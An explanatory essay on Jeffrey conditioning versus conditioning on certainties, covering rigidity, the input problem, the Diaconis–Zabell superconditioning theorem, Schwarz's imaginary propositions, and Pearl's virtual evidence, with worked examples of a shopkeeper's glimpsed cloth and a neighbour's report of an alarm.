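# Jeffrey Conditioning and Conditioning on Certainties: Uncertain Evidence and Where It Comes From

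## Two rules for changing beliefs

Jeffrey conditioning is a rule for revising degrees of belief when an experience changes the probabilities of some possibilities without making any of them certain. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) proposed it as a generalisation of conditioning, the standard updating rule of Bayesian probability theory, under which an agent learns by becoming certain of something. The mathematics of both rules is short, and almost nobody disputes it. The disputes are about what an agent should take from a given experience as input to the rules, and how much weight that input deserves.

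### Credences at a single moment

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A shopkeeper with a credence of .56 that a piece of cloth will sell tomorrow thinks a sale slightly more likely than not. Bayesians hold that a rational agent's credences obey the axioms of probability: no credence is negative, a logical truth has credence 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

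Rescorla notes in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* that Bayesians also commonly use "certain" to mean "has credence 1". This does little harm when there are few possibilities, but it can mislead when there are infinitely many. Meacham (2015), in *Understanding Conditionalization*, gives the example of a fair coin tossed infinitely many times. One should have credence 1 that it lands tails at least once, but one shouldn't be certain of it.

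The conditional probability of H given E, written P(H|E), is the probability of H on the supposition that E is true. Its definition is

P(H|E) = P(H & E) / P(E),

which makes sense only when P(E) is above zero. If the shopkeeper gives probability .40 to the cloth's being violet, and .32 to its being violet and selling, then her probability of a sale given violet is .32/.40, or .8.

A partition is a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and each member of the set is a cell. If the shopkeeper knows that the cloth is green, blue or violet, those three colours form a partition. The law of total probability connects the cells with everything else. The probability of any proposition H is the average of its probabilities given the cells, weighted by how probable the cells are:

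P(H) = P(H|E₁)P(E₁) + … + P(H|Eₙ)P(Eₙ).

All of this relates credences that an agent holds at the same moment. The axioms alone don't connect Monday's credences with Tuesday's, so an account of learning needs a further rule.

### Conditioning

Let P stand for the agent's old credences and Q for her new ones. Conditioning, which some authors call strict conditioning, is the rule that an agent who becomes certain of E, and learns nothing else, should take as her new credence in each proposition H her old credence in H given E:

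Q(H) = P(H|E).

As Meacham describes it, the agent moves all her credence onto E and spreads it so that the possibilities within E keep their old ratios. Suppose the shopkeeper gives green, blue and violet the probabilities .30, .30 and .40, and then becomes certain that the cloth isn't violet. Violet drops to 0, and green and blue, which were equally probable, rise to .50 each. Meacham regards the rule as an ideal for agents to aim at, comparable to a description of perfect tournament chess, and he argues that no simple rule could also allow for how slowly real people think.

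Jeffrey showed in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983) that an agent's new probabilities Q come from the old probabilities P by conditioning on E if and only if the agent is now certain of E and every proposition has the same probability given E as before. Becoming certain of E is therefore not enough to make conditioning correct. The second condition is easy to forget because in simple cases it holds without anyone checking. When applied to every cell of a partition, it is called rigidity.

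### Jeffrey's rule

Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, gave an early statement of conditioning in his essay "Truth and Probability", published in 1931. He also noted there that people often think they perceive or remember something without being sure of it, and that this still seems to give them some ground for belief.

Jeffrey takes a fuller example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare. She knows the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinks the two are about equally likely. After hearing the recording, she is roughly .9 confident that the reader is Gielgud. Something definite in the voice rightly raised her confidence, but she can't put it into a sentence that she is now certain is true. Whether her new confidence still rests on such a certainty is disputed, but Jeffrey's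 rule lets her update without finding one.

The input to the rule is a Jeffrey shift, which consists of a partition together with the new probabilities that an experience gives to its cells. Two lines then settle every other credence. The law of total probability holds for the new credences as it did for the old, so

Q(H) = Q(H|E₁)Q(E₁) + … + Q(H|Eₙ)Q(Eₙ).

By rigidity, Q(H|E) equals P(H|E) for each cell E. Substituting gives

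Q(H) = P(H|E₁)Q(E₁) + … + P(H|Eₙ)Q(Eₙ).

The last line is Jeffrey conditioning, which Jeffrey called "probability kinematics". The agent averages her old conditional probabilities, weighted by the new probabilities of the cells. If one cell E gets probability 1 and the rest get 0, the sum reduces to Q(H) = P(H|E), which is conditioning. Most writers therefore treat conditioning as a special case of Jeffrey's rule. Meacham thinks this depends on whether one states conditioning as a rule for each new piece of evidence or for all the evidence that arrives over an interval.

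In Jeffrey's best-known example, a shopkeeper glimpses a piece of cloth in poor light, and her probabilities for its possible colours change. Her probability of selling it tomorrow, given each colour, stays the same.

| Colour | Before the glimpse | After the glimpse | Chance of a sale, given the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | .30 | .70 | .4 |
| Blue | .30 | .25 | .4 |
| Violet | .40 | .05 | .8 |

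Before the glimpse, the probability of a sale was (.30 × .4) + (.30 × .4) + (.40 × .8) = .56. Afterwards it is (.70 × .4) + (.25 × .4) + (.05 × .8) = .42. The probability fell only because the cloth is now much less likely to be violet, the color that sells best, and not because she learned anything about her customers.

The calculation depends on the assumption of rigidity. If the same glimpse had also revealed a stain, and a stain halves the chance of a sale whatever the colour, the figures in the last column would have changed too, and the right answer would be .21. The shopkeeper could repair the calculation by using a finer partition, whose cells combine a colour with the presence or absence of a stain. Jeffrey points out that rigidity holds trivially for the finest partition, whose cells settle every question, since given "green and sold" the probability of a sale is 1 both before and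 after. But an agent who used that partition would have to supply a new probability for every complete possibility herself, which would leave nothing for the rule to calculate.

Rigidity also explains why an agent who gains a new certainty sometimes ought not to condition on it. In Rescorla's version of such a case, someone sees a vase in dim light. Her initial credences are 1/4 that it is blue, 1/4 that it is green and 1/2 that it is neither. After looking, her credences are 1/100 for blue, 99/100 for green and 0 for neither, so she is now certain that the vase is blue or green. Conditioning her initial credences on "blue or green" would make the two colors equally likely, which contradicts what she has just seen. The proposition that the vase is green and a fair coin landed heads would then have probability 1/4. Jeffrey's rule gives it 99/200, which is plainly the better answer.

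Conditioning went wrong because the probability of green given "blue or green" rose from 1/2 to 99/100 during the look. Rescorla's remedy is to build causation into the rule, so that an agent should condition on E only when her new certainty of E causes all the other changes in her credences. Jeffrey's two conditions already exclude this case without reference to causes.

As Jeffrey insisted, neither rule is correct for every change of belief. When its stated conditions hold, each rule follows from the requirement that the old and new credences both obey the probability axioms. Otherwise, nothing justifies using it.

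### How strongly an input favours one possibility

The new probability of .70 for green reflects both the glimpse and what the shopkeeper thought beforehand. Bayesians often use odds to describe the change itself. The odds of one possibility against another are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second, and the Bayes factor is the new odds divided by the old odds. The odds of green against violet went from .30/.40, or .75, to .70/.05, or 14, so the Bayes factor is about 18.7. For green against blue, it is only 2.8.

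A large Bayes factor can go with a modest final probability. In an example from James Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, a beer drinker is at first .95 confident that his glass holds lager and .05 confident that it holds ale. After one sip, he is .45 confident of lager and .55 confident of ale. The sip's Bayes factor for ale over lager is about 23, but it leaves him close to undecided.

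When an agent conditions on data, the new probability of A divided by its old probability is P(data|A)/P(data), as Jeffrey (1993) notes in *From Logical Empiricism to Radical Probabilism*. Dividing this quotient by the corresponding one for a rival B gives the Bayes factor, P(data|A)/P(data|B), which is how many times more probable the data are if A is true than if B is. An agent can also start with Bayes factors and calculate the new probabilities from them. Computer scientists use a similar method called virtual evidence.

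### What happens to a certainty

A proposition that gets probability 1 by conditioning keeps it under all later conditioning. If P(E) = 1, then the negation of E has probability 0, and so does its conjunction with any other proposition F. All of F's probability therefore lies where E is true, so P(E|F) = 1 for any F the agent could condition on next. A shopkeeper who has conditioned on "the cloth is not violet" can't raise the probability that it is violet above 0 by conditioning, however many customers describe it as violet.

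This matters because people can be certain of falsehoods. Rescorla stresses that scientists condition on meter readings, carbon dates and fossil counts, and that they can get any of these wrong. An agent who conditions on a mistaken reading will keep the mistaken belief as long as she learns only by conditioning.

A Jeffrey shift can be reversed. Suppose that after the glimpse a second experience returns the colours to .30, .30 and .40. The chance of a sale given each colour has not changed, so the probability of a sale returns to .56, and every other credence also returns to its earlier value. The one exception is a shift that gives violet a probability of exactly 0, which is as permanent as any certainty because it leaves no probabilities given violet from which to recover the earlier credences.

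### Dogmatic and radical probabilism

Jeffrey called his outlook radical probabilism. In his *Curriculum Vitae* he applies the label to *Probability and the Art of Judgment*, his 1992 essay collection. Joyce quotes him as writing in 1988 that "in principle, all knowledge might be merely probable". Jeffrey was arguing against the philosopher C. I. Lewis's 1946 claim that if anything is to be probable, something must be certain.

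The opposing view is dogmatic probabilism, on which every rational change of belief comes from conditioning on something the agent has learned with certainty. Abram Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* credits that term to Jeffrey as well. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, a paper on Jeffrey's epistemology, similarly calls it a "dogma" that only learning certainties can justify a change of belief.

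Radical probabilism gives up more of the dogmatic view than Jeffrey's rule does. Demski breaks that view into five assumptions: an agent has different credences at different times; at each time they obey the axioms; only observations give her reason to change them; she is certain of an observation once she has made it; and the update is rigid. Someone who adopts Jeffrey's rule gives up the certainty of observations but keeps rigidity. A radical probabilist insists only on the first two assumptions, and so accepts that some rational changes of mind may follow neither Jeffrey's rule nor conditioning on certainties. She may still be certain of some things, but she claims that rational learning need not rest on certainty.

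"Dogmatic" has a different meaning in the theory of perception, where dogmatism is the view that an experience as of a green cloth gives a person some justification for believing that the cloth is green, even if she has no independent reason to trust her eyes. That view does not involve certainty, and someone could consistently hold it while rejecting dogmatic probabilism.

### The input problem

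Conditioning requires a proposition E, and Jeffrey's rule requires a partition and a set of new probabilities. The input problem is how to justify these inputs.

Jeffrey challenged conditioning by asking what exactly the "new evidence" was supposed to be, and remarked that the senses are not telegraph lines carrying observation sentences from the outside world. In an imaginary dialogue by Demski, a dogmatic probabilist asks Jeffrey the same question, requesting "a constructive story for where my updates come from".

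Part of the problem calls for an input rule, which determines what input an agent should take from an experience, given her earlier beliefs. Suppose a customer beside the shopkeeper glimpses the same cloth in the same light, but he had good reason to expect violet and she did not. Should he also move to .70 for green, or should he stop lower, and if so, how much lower? An answer would be at least part of an input rule.

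The other part concerns the input process, which is how probable each input is in each state of the world and under each act of the agent. A justification must include a model of this process wherever somebody can select or alter the inputs. For example, an employer asks an applicant for three letters of reference and lets him choose the writers. Three warm letters arrive, and she reads each one correctly. But if almost any applicant can find three admirers, warm letters were nearly as probable from a weak candidate as from a strong one, so the Bayes factor between strong and weak is close to 1. The same letters would have been much stronger evidence if she had picked the writers herself, at random from everyone he had worked for.

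## A cloth seen by candlelight: is there a certain observation underneath?

When the shopkeeper glimpses the cloth by candlelight, her credence that it is green rises from .30 to .70. Jeffrey thought that in cases like this there is very often no proposition that the observer has become certain of and can condition on to get her new credence. A dogmatic probabilist will think there must be one, if only about how the cloth looked, and that the shopkeeper gets .70 by conditioning on it. Jeffrey's rule would then be a shortcut for people who haven't worked out what their evidence is.

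### Jeffrey's argument

Explaining the change by conditioning would require a proposition that the shopkeeper is certain of after looking. The proposition would also have to be precise enough that conditioning her old credences on it gives exactly .70, .25 and .05.

She is now certain that she looked at a cloth, that the light was poor and, let us suppose, that the cloth looked greenish. Jeffrey points out that when an experience produces several new certainties like these, conditioning on one can give a different result from conditioning on another. He argues that conditioning on all of them together doesn't generally solve the problem, because even their conjunction usually leaves too much out.

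For example, suppose the shopkeeper is certain that the cloth looked greenish. Before looking, she thought a greenish-looking glimpse was equally likely to be clear, which would justify a credence of .70 in green, or dull, which would justify only .50. Conditioning on "it looked greenish" takes her to the average, .60, which is too low if her glimpse was clear. She could add that the glimpse was one of the clearer ones, but clear glimpses also differ from one another in more ways than she can describe.

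A sentence that captured exactly how the cloth looked would solve this, but she can't produce one. Jeffrey says the listener who recognised Gielgud's voice wouldn't recognise the right description of it, which would be immensely long, even if somebody else wrote it out for her. He suspects that people assume such a sentence must exist because there was clearly something definite in the sound. But people recognise friends by their faces and handwriting, and foods by their smell and weight, without being able to say how, and nobody thinks them irrational for that.

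Jeffrey also quotes Ramsey's remark about unsure perceptions and memories, which was aimed at the economist John Maynard Keynes. On Keynes's theory, the rational degree of belief in a proposition depends on its relation to what one knows for certain, so an unsure perception gives no ground for belief unless one also knows something for certain. Keynes could have answered that Ramsey does know for certain that he seems to perceive or remember the thing.

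### The experience, the retina and the memory

That answer makes the experience itself the certain evidence. In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz (2018) describes how natural it is to reach this view. He looks through a window and sees rain running down the street. His eyes alone can't rule out that the stream is vodka, that a film crew is staging the rain or that someone has replaced the window with a screen. They seem to rule out only possibilities in which things look different from how they look now, so what he has learned for certain would seem to concern appearances. C. I. Lewis thought that every probability needs a certainty, and he looked for it in appearances. According to Schwarz, Jeffrey called this view "hardcore empiricism".

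One problem is that people are often ignorant or mistaken about how things appear to them. If someone asks the shopkeeper whether the cloth looked green or bluish green, she may well hesitate. She could retreat to saying that the cloth looked *like this*, which is hard to get wrong. But to condition on that, she would have needed, before the glimpse, a credence that the cloth would look like this given that it was green, and another given that it was violet. At that point she had no way to pick out what "this" was. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell thought it forced or unrealistic to expect people to have prior probabilities for many kinds of sensory experience.

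The signal from her retina is a better candidate in one respect, because it is a precise physical event that either happened or did not. But the shopkeeper has no opinion about whether this particular pattern of cells fired, so she isn't certain of it. Jeffrey required that she be able to formulate the sentence and be prepared to condition on it, and a fact about her nerves that she has never considered meets neither requirement. His remark that the senses are not telegraph lines applies here, because the signal that traveled from her eye to her brain did not arrive as a sentence for her to believe.

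Appealing to memory doesn't solve the problem either. That evening she may be certain that she remembers a greenish cloth, but this is as coarse as "it looked greenish" was at the time. She may be unsure whether she remembers the exact shade correctly, and Ramsey's example explicitly covers people who think they remember something but aren't sure.

Jeffrey's argument seems to me to show that an ordinary person couldn't knowingly condition on any of these. It doesn't rule out something else serving as the evidence. But conditioning on a proposition at least explains where the new numbers come from, because they are the old conditional probabilities. If there is no proposition, something else has to explain why the shopkeeper should move to .70 and not to .50 or .90.

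### Carnap's question

Rudolf Carnap, who spent much of his career on inductive logic, put this to Jeffrey in letters they exchanged in 1957, which Jeffrey printed in "Carnap's Empiricism" (1975). According to Schwarz, Carnap had considered relaxing conditioning in much the way Jeffrey proposed, but gave up because he couldn't find an input rule to go with it. Schwarz adds that nobody since has found a plausible one, and that many philosophers believe there is none.

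A table that matched each kind of experience to fixed new probabilities would ignore what the person already believed. Suppose a certain kind of glimpse always called for a probability of .70 that the cloth is green. Then even a shopkeeper who knew that every other cloth in the house was violet would have to move to .70. Similarly, Schwarz's belief about the weather should depend on whether he has heard that people are filming a rain scene outside. So the new probabilities must depend on the old ones, but Jeffrey's rule doesn't specify how.

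Schwarz concludes that Jeffrey's rule can't replace conditioning as a norm of learning. When rigidity holds, the rule follows from the probability axioms, so it requires nothing beyond coherent credences. But a chemist who dips litmus paper into a solution is surely not free to draw any coherent conclusion he likes from the colour. Jeffrey agreed, as Schwarz acknowledges, that there are norms beyond coherence, but he didn't supply them.

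Conditioning has a version of the same problem. The rule "condition on what you have learned" is incomplete until something determines which proposition the agent learned from a given experience. The defender of certainty therefore needs a proposition that comes from the experience, not just one that would yield the right probabilities if the agent conditioned on it.

### The superconditioning theorem

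Propositions outside the agent's own stock are easy to find. In 1982 Diaconis and Zabell worked out exactly when a change of credences could have come from conditioning on such a proposition.

Let P be the shopkeeper's old credences and Q her new ones. Imagine a larger space of possibilities with probabilities R. It contains every proposition that she has a credence in, with the same probability that P gives it, and it also contains propositions that she may never have thought of. The change from P to Q is a case of superconditioning if this larger space contains a hidden event X, with a probability above zero, such that

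R(A|X) = Q(A)

for every proposition A that she has a credence in. Diaconis and Zabell proved that one can construct such a space if and only if there is a number B such that

Q(A) ≤ B × P(A)

for every A.

The condition is necessary. If X exists, then Q(A) = R(A & X)/R(X). A and X together can't be more probable than A alone, so Q(A) is at most P(A)/R(X), and the condition holds with B = 1/R(X).

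To go the other way, one builds the event. When the number of possibilities is finite, take each possibility w to which P gives a positive probability, and let the probability of X given w be

R(X|w) = Q(w) / (B × P(w)).

The condition ensures that this never exceeds 1. Multiplying by P(w) and summing over all possibilities gives R(X) = 1/B, and Bayes' theorem then gives R(w|X) = Q(w), as required.

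For the cloth, the ratios of new to old credence are .70/.30 = 2.33 for green, .25/.30 = .83 for blue and .05/.40 = .125 for violet. The smallest B that works is the largest of these, 2.33. Dividing each ratio by 2.33 gives the probability of the hidden event given each colour.

| Colour | Old credence | Probability of X, given the colour | Product | Product divided by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
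| Green | .30 | 1 | .300 | .70 |
| Blue | .30 | .357 | .107 | .25 |
| Violet | .40 | .054 | .021 | .05 |

The products add up to about .43, which is the probability that X had before the glimpse.

X could be the sound of a bell rung by an assistant who knows the colour of the cloth. He always rings if the cloth is green, about 36% of the time if it is blue, and about 5% of the time if it is violet. A shopkeeper who knows this, hears the bell and conditions on it will have the same credences about the colour as the shopkeeper who glimpsed the cloth. If the assistant responds only to the colour, her credence in a sale tomorrow will also be .42, as it was under Jeffrey's rule.

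### What the hidden event proves

In a finite space, the condition on B fails only if something that had probability 0 acquires a positive probability. Every other change of credence has a hidden event, so a dogmatic probabilist can maintain that the agent behaved as if she had conditioned on that event.

But the shopkeeper had no bell. The figures 1, .357 and .054 came from dividing her new credences by her old ones, and the only reason to think they describe her evidence is that they lead back to those new credences. Suppose she had badly wanted the cloth to be violet, and the same glimpse had left her with credences of .05 for green, .25 for blue and .70 for violet. The same method gives a bell for this change too, one that rings with probability .095 if the cloth is green, .476 if it is blue and 1 if it is violet, and whose prior probability of ringing is .57. We can therefore construct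 a bell whether her new credences come from good eyesight or from wishful thinking.

Likelihoods that could justify the update would have to come from somewhere other than the update itself. Someone might hold up hundreds of cloths by candlelight and record how often each colour gives the shopkeeper this kind of glimpse. Suppose 20% of green cloths do, 15% of blue ones and 10% of violet ones. Conditioning on such a glimpse would then give her .41 for green, .31 for blue and .28 for violet, so her .70 for green would have been much too high. A hidden event built from her own update could not be used to detect this error, because its likelihoods are chosen to reproduce whatever update she made.

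The recipe doesn't even determine what the hidden event is. If we halve all the probabilities in the table, we get an event that occurs with probability .5, .179 or .027 depending on the colour, and conditioning on it produces the same new credences. The two events differ in what follows if they don't occur. In the original construction the bell always rings for green, so silence would make the shopkeeper certain that the cloth was not green. With the halved probabilities, silence would leave her credence in green at .19. Her actual change of credence is compatible with both events, because it fixes only the ratios between the likelihoods. These ratios are the Bayes factors of 2.8 and 18.7, which can be calculated from her old and new odds without mentioning a hidden event.

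So the theorem removes one possible argument for radical probabilism, that conditioning formally can't produce changes like the shopkeeper's. But it doesn't show that she, or anything in her, was ever certain of the event.

### All the ways a glimpse might go

Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, gets a more demanding test by asking about every set of credences that an agent might end up with, and not only about the one she adopts. Suppose that an experience could leave her with any of the credences Q₁, …, Qₙ. He proves that one can represent all of these changes at once, as conditioning on the cells of a single hidden partition, if and only if there are weights b₁, …, bₙ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, such that

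P(w) = b₁Q₁(w) + … + bₙQₙ(w)

for every possibility w. Her old credences must be a weighted average of her possible new ones, and the weights are the prior probabilities of the hidden cells.

Some agents fail this test even though each of their possible changes passes the test of Diaconis and Zabell. Suppose a shopkeeper's credence in green starts at .30, and any glimpse by candlelight will raise it to either .50 or .70, whatever colour the cloth is. Either change alone could come from conditioning on a hidden event. But no partition of hidden evidence could produce only these two changes, because no average of .50 and .70 is as low as .30. Some cells of the partition would have to lower her credence in green.

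Huttegger takes his condition to be necessary for rational learning, at least as a first approximation. If an agent's possible changes in belief violate it, they couldn't all be responses to a single partition of evidence, even in principle. He doesn't think the condition is sufficient, and he allows that the hidden propositions may be mere "mathematical artifacts". In an example he adapts from the philosopher Kevin Dorst, an agent will end up in one of two states of belief, and in either state she will be .9 confident that she is in the other. Something has clearly gone wrong with her, yet she satisfies the condition if she now gives each state a credence of .5, since that is the average of .1 and .9, her two possible future credences in it.

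He also uses the theorem to comment on a reply to Jeffrey by David Lewis (not C. I. Lewis). Lewis said that he and Jeffrey were advising different people. His own advice to condition was for an idealised subject who never mistakes her evidence, and so can only lose by hedging against a mistake, while Jeffrey's advice was for fallible people. Huttegger thinks the theorem weakens this contrast, because a fallible agent whose shifts meet his condition has an ideal counterpart who makes the same changes by conditioning. That is true, but the counterpart may be conditioning on an artifact. Lewis's ideal subject needs a proposition that really is her evidence, and Jeffrey and his opponents disagreed about whether there is one.

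The hidden propositions might be real in one setting. The philosopher Brian Skyrms described an automaton whose engineer can see its credences shift but has no access to its machine language, where the automaton may be conditioning on something definite. People might be similar, conditioning below the level of consciousness. Huttegger's theorem gives a condition that the visible shifts must meet for this account to be possible. Finding out whether the account is true of people would require studying their brains.

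### Certainty about one's own credence

Skyrms also proposed a much more readily available candidate for what the shopkeeper learns with certainty, a proposition about her own credences. After the glimpse, she may be certain that her credences are now .70 for green, .25 for blue and .05 for violet. She could have considered in advance the possibility of ending up with them, and she can condition on it now.

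This works if she trusted her later self, a requirement philosophers call the reflection principle. Before the glimpse, her probability that the cloth was green, given that she would come to have these credences, must have been .70, and her probabilities for the other colours must also have matched her later credences. If her credences also provide no evidence about a sale beyond what the colour provides, then conditioning on them gives .42 for a sale, and she has carried out a Jeffrey update by becoming certain of what her credences are.

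Unlike the recipe for a hidden event, this proposal excludes some updates. Suppose the shopkeeper knew that candlelight makes her overrate green, and thought that when she reached .70 the cloth would be green only half the time. Conditioning on "I have reached .70" would then take her to .50. So an agent can't justify an arbitrary shift just by noticing that it has happened.

Schwarz objects that the proposal doesn't answer Carnap's question. If she learns that she has become 70% confident, he still wants to know how the glimpse and her earlier beliefs made 70% the appropriate figure. Huttegger similarly observes that a proposition about her new credence describes the effect of what she learned, not the information that caused it, though he thinks it can still stand in for an experience she can't put into words. I think Schwarz's objection is correct but incomplete, because her earlier trust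 in her eyes could itself be well or badly founded. If she had a long record of what colour the cloth turned out to be when she reached .70, that record would support the figure, and she would need her certainty about her own state only to find the relevant entries.

The proposal also assumes that she knows her own credences exactly. Huttegger notes that this assumption, which philosophers call luminosity, is controversial. A person who can't say whether the cloth looked green or bluish green may be no better at saying whether her credence is .70 or .66.

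### Schwarz's imaginary propositions

Schwarz's own solution is to give the agent certainties that aren't about anything. He reaches it by asking how to design a robot that learns from its senses. The robot needs a probability for receiving each sensory signal in each state of the world, so that it can work backwards from the signal to the world, but it doesn't need to know any electrochemistry. Its designer can add a set of bare tags to the things it has probabilities for, one tag for each signal it can distinguish. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the corresponding tag and conditions on it.

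Formally, each possibility in the enlarged space pairs a way the world might be with a tag. Schwarz calls sets of worlds "real" propositions and sets of tags "imaginary" ones, by analogy with real and imaginary numbers. An imaginary proposition rules out no way the world might be, so the robot can be certain of it without risk of being wrong.

In Schwarz's example, the robot initially gives red, green and blue a probability of 1/3 each. The probability of a particular tag is 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. When the signal arrives, the robot conditions on the tag, so green rises to 1/2 and red and blue fall to 1/4 each. The robot's probabilities for colours alone undergo a Jeffrey shift, with no colour becoming certain. Schwarz prefers to reserve "degrees of belief" for the probabilities of real propositions. On his account, beliefs about the world typically change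 by Jeffrey's rule, while the larger set of probabilities that includes the tags changes by conditioning.

This avoids most of Jeffrey's objections to certain observations. The agent doesn't have to put the tag into words, attend to it or treat it as a premise, and she doesn't need an infallible grasp of how things appear to her. This account also meets C. I. Lewis's demand for something certain, but he would hardly have welcomed it, because the certainty contains no knowledge of anything, and its bearing on the world depends entirely on the agent's prior probabilities.

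The arithmetic is the same as for Diaconis and Zabell's hidden event, but the tag's likelihoods are part of the agent's state before the signal arrives, so they can determine her new credences. The hidden event's likelihoods had to be worked out from those credences afterwards. We can therefore answer a question that Jeffrey's rule left open, which is how a customer should update if he glimpses the same cloth but has good reason to expect violet. Suppose his old credences were .10 for green, .10 for blue and .80 for violet. Suppose also that the glimpse gives him the same tag as the shopkeeper, and that for both of them its likelihoods are proportional to 1, .357 and .054. Then he should move to .56 for green, .20 for blue and .24 for violet. His credence in green ends below her .70 because it started lower.

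So Schwarz does have an input rule, since an experience and the agent's prior state together fix the input. Whether the input is a good one depends on the likelihoods, and he admits that his model doesn't justify them. An agent with sufficiently strange priors could treat the experience of red litmus paper as strong evidence that the paper is blue, or that Johannes Kepler poisoned Tycho Brahe, and still follow the model perfectly. Schwarz thinks there must be further constraints on priors, and he considers several possible sources. The constraints may be basic norms with no deeper explanation. They may come from what it is to have a belief about red things, if a state counts as such a belief partly because red things normally cause it. Or the agent's probability for some circumstance, given a tag, may be justified because it matches the objective chance of that circumstance, given the signal.

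The last suggestion is the easiest for the shopkeeper to use, since she could look at many cloths in the same light and record how often a certain kind of glimpse came from a green one. It would be harder to apply to her senses as a whole, because she has to know which cloths are green to keep such a record, and she would ordinarily learn this by looking at them in daylight.

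## A neighbour's call about an alarm: probabilities or likelihood ratios?

The shopkeeper saw the cloth for herself, but people often get uncertain evidence from somebody else, as a number. Suppose a homeowner is away and a neighbour phones to say, "I'm 80% sure your alarm rang." How probable should she now think a break-in is?

Before the call, she gave a burglary that weekend a probability of .01. Her alarm rings with probability .95 if there is a burglary and .01 if there isn't. The neighbour only heard a noise, so his call is evidence about a burglary only because it is evidence about whether the alarm rang.

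The neighbour's 80% could be the probability the owner should now give to the alarm having rung. It is then a Jeffrey shift, with .80 for "rang" and .20 for "did not ring". Or it could describe how strongly the noise favours "rang" over "did not ring", so that the noise was four times as probable with the alarm ringing as without it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a method for this second kind of input in 1988 and called it virtual evidence.

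### The two calculations

Before the call, the probability that the alarm rang was (.95 × .01) + (.01 × .99) = .0194. Since false alarms are slightly more common than real ones, the probability of a burglary given that it rang is only .0095/.0194, or .49. Given that it did not ring, the probability is about .0005.

If .80 is the new probability of the alarm, Jeffrey's rule gives

Q(burglary) = (.49 × .80) + (.0005 × .20) = .39.

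Virtual evidence starts from a weight λ for each cell of the partition, proportional to how probable the evidence is if that cell is true:

Q(H) = [λ₁P(H & E₁) + … + λₙP(H & Eₙ)] / [λ₁P(E₁) + … + λₙP(Eₙ)].

Only the ratios between the weights matter. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (2025) describes the operation as a generalisation of ordinary evidence, which sets the probability of some outcomes to zero, whereas virtual evidence rescales them by any non-negative weights. With weights of 4 for "rang" and 1 for "did not ring", the owner gets

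Q(burglary) = (4 × .0095 + 1 × .0005) / (4 × .0194 + 1 × .9806) = .036.

| | 80% as a new probability | 80% as a 4:1 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, before the call | .019 | .019 |
| Alarm, after the call | .80 | .073 |
| Burglary, after the call | .39 | .036 |
| Bayes factor for the alarm | about 202 | 4 |

Burglary ends up about half as probable as the alarm on either reading of the number, so the tenfold gap comes from the alarm's probability. Taking .80 as the new probability overrides her prior of .019, whereas taking it as a ratio multiplies her prior odds by 4, from about 1 to 50 to about 4 to 50. The two calculations would agree if her prior for the alarm had been .5.

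### Pearl's case for ratios

The neighbour doesn't know how often this alarm rings, but the owner does. If the neighbour supplies a likelihood ratio and the owner supplies the prior, each contributes what they know. If she adopts his probability of .80 instead, she ignores what she knows about the alarm. She would arrive at .80 even if she knew that an electrician had almost certainly disconnected it on Friday.

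*The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind* (Jacobs 2019) quotes the computer scientists Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche on this difference. Jeffrey's rule takes as input the evidence's effect on the agent's beliefs, which depends partly on her prior beliefs, while Pearl's method takes only the strength of the evidence. Pearl and his colleague Moisés Goldszmidt labelled these inputs "all things considered" and "nothing else considered", respectively. *Quantum Belief Characterization* (2026) similarly treats a new probability as meaningful only relative to the agent's current beliefs, and gives this as the reason the order of several Jeffrey shifts can matter.

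Likelihood ratios are also easy to use in software. Pearl worked with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. To enter the neighbour's report, a programmer adds a variable that depends only on the alarm, gives it a probability of .8 if the alarm rang and .2 if it did not, and marks it as observed. Standard algorithms then update the other variables. The added variable resembles the hidden bell in the candlelit shop, except that its likelihoods aren't derived from the update. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) uses this method to feed a neural network's predictions into a Bayesian network. In its example, a variable observed "with probability .8" ends up below .8 because the network combines this evidence with its prior.

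Jeffrey largely agreed, and he used Bayes factors himself to separate the evidence from the prior. His rule never required anyone to adopt a probability because somebody else announced it, since the probabilities in a Jeffrey shift are the ones the agent reaches herself. If the owner hears the call, remembers how rarely the alarm rings and settles on a probability of .073, Jeffrey's rule gives (.49 × .073) + (.0005 × .927), which is again .036.

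Any Jeffrey shift can be translated into virtual evidence, and vice versa, as long as no cell goes from zero to a positive probability. Marchetti and Antonucci (2018) set out the translation in *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks*. To turn a Jeffrey shift into virtual evidence, one divides each new probability by the old one, which is how the hidden bell got its likelihoods. To go back, one multiplies each old probability by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The choice between .39 and .036 therefore depends on what the neighbour's 80% measures, not on the formulas.

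### Correction, improvement and three medical tests

Jacobs proposes using Jeffrey's rule to correct beliefs and Pearl's to improve them. He would use Jeffrey's rule when the input is a surprising new state of affairs that the agent has to adjust to, and Pearl's when it is further information to combine with what she already thinks. He admits this guidance is vague. The neighbour's call, for instance, seems to be both a surprise and further information.

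In his account, the input to Pearl's rule is a function that gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. Unlike the probabilities in a Jeffrey shift, these numbers need not add up to 1. The two rules agree when the evidence is certain, but can otherwise give very different answers. In a textbook problem by David Barber, much like the one above but with a better alarm, we are 70% sure we heard the alarm and have to find the probability of a burglary. Barber used Jeffrey's rule and got 69%, whereas Pearl's rule gives 2%.

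Jacobs also proves that Jeffrey's rule leaves an agent's beliefs unchanged when the input matches what she already predicted, while Pearl's does so when the evidence favours no outcome over any other. Suppose the neighbour had said it was fifty-fifty whether the alarm rang. As a likelihood ratio, this is 1:1 and changes nothing. As a new probability, it raises her confidence that the alarm rang from .019 to .50 and that there was a burglary from .01 to about .25. If he only meant that he couldn't tell what the noise was, it would be absurd for her to become that much more worried about a burglary.

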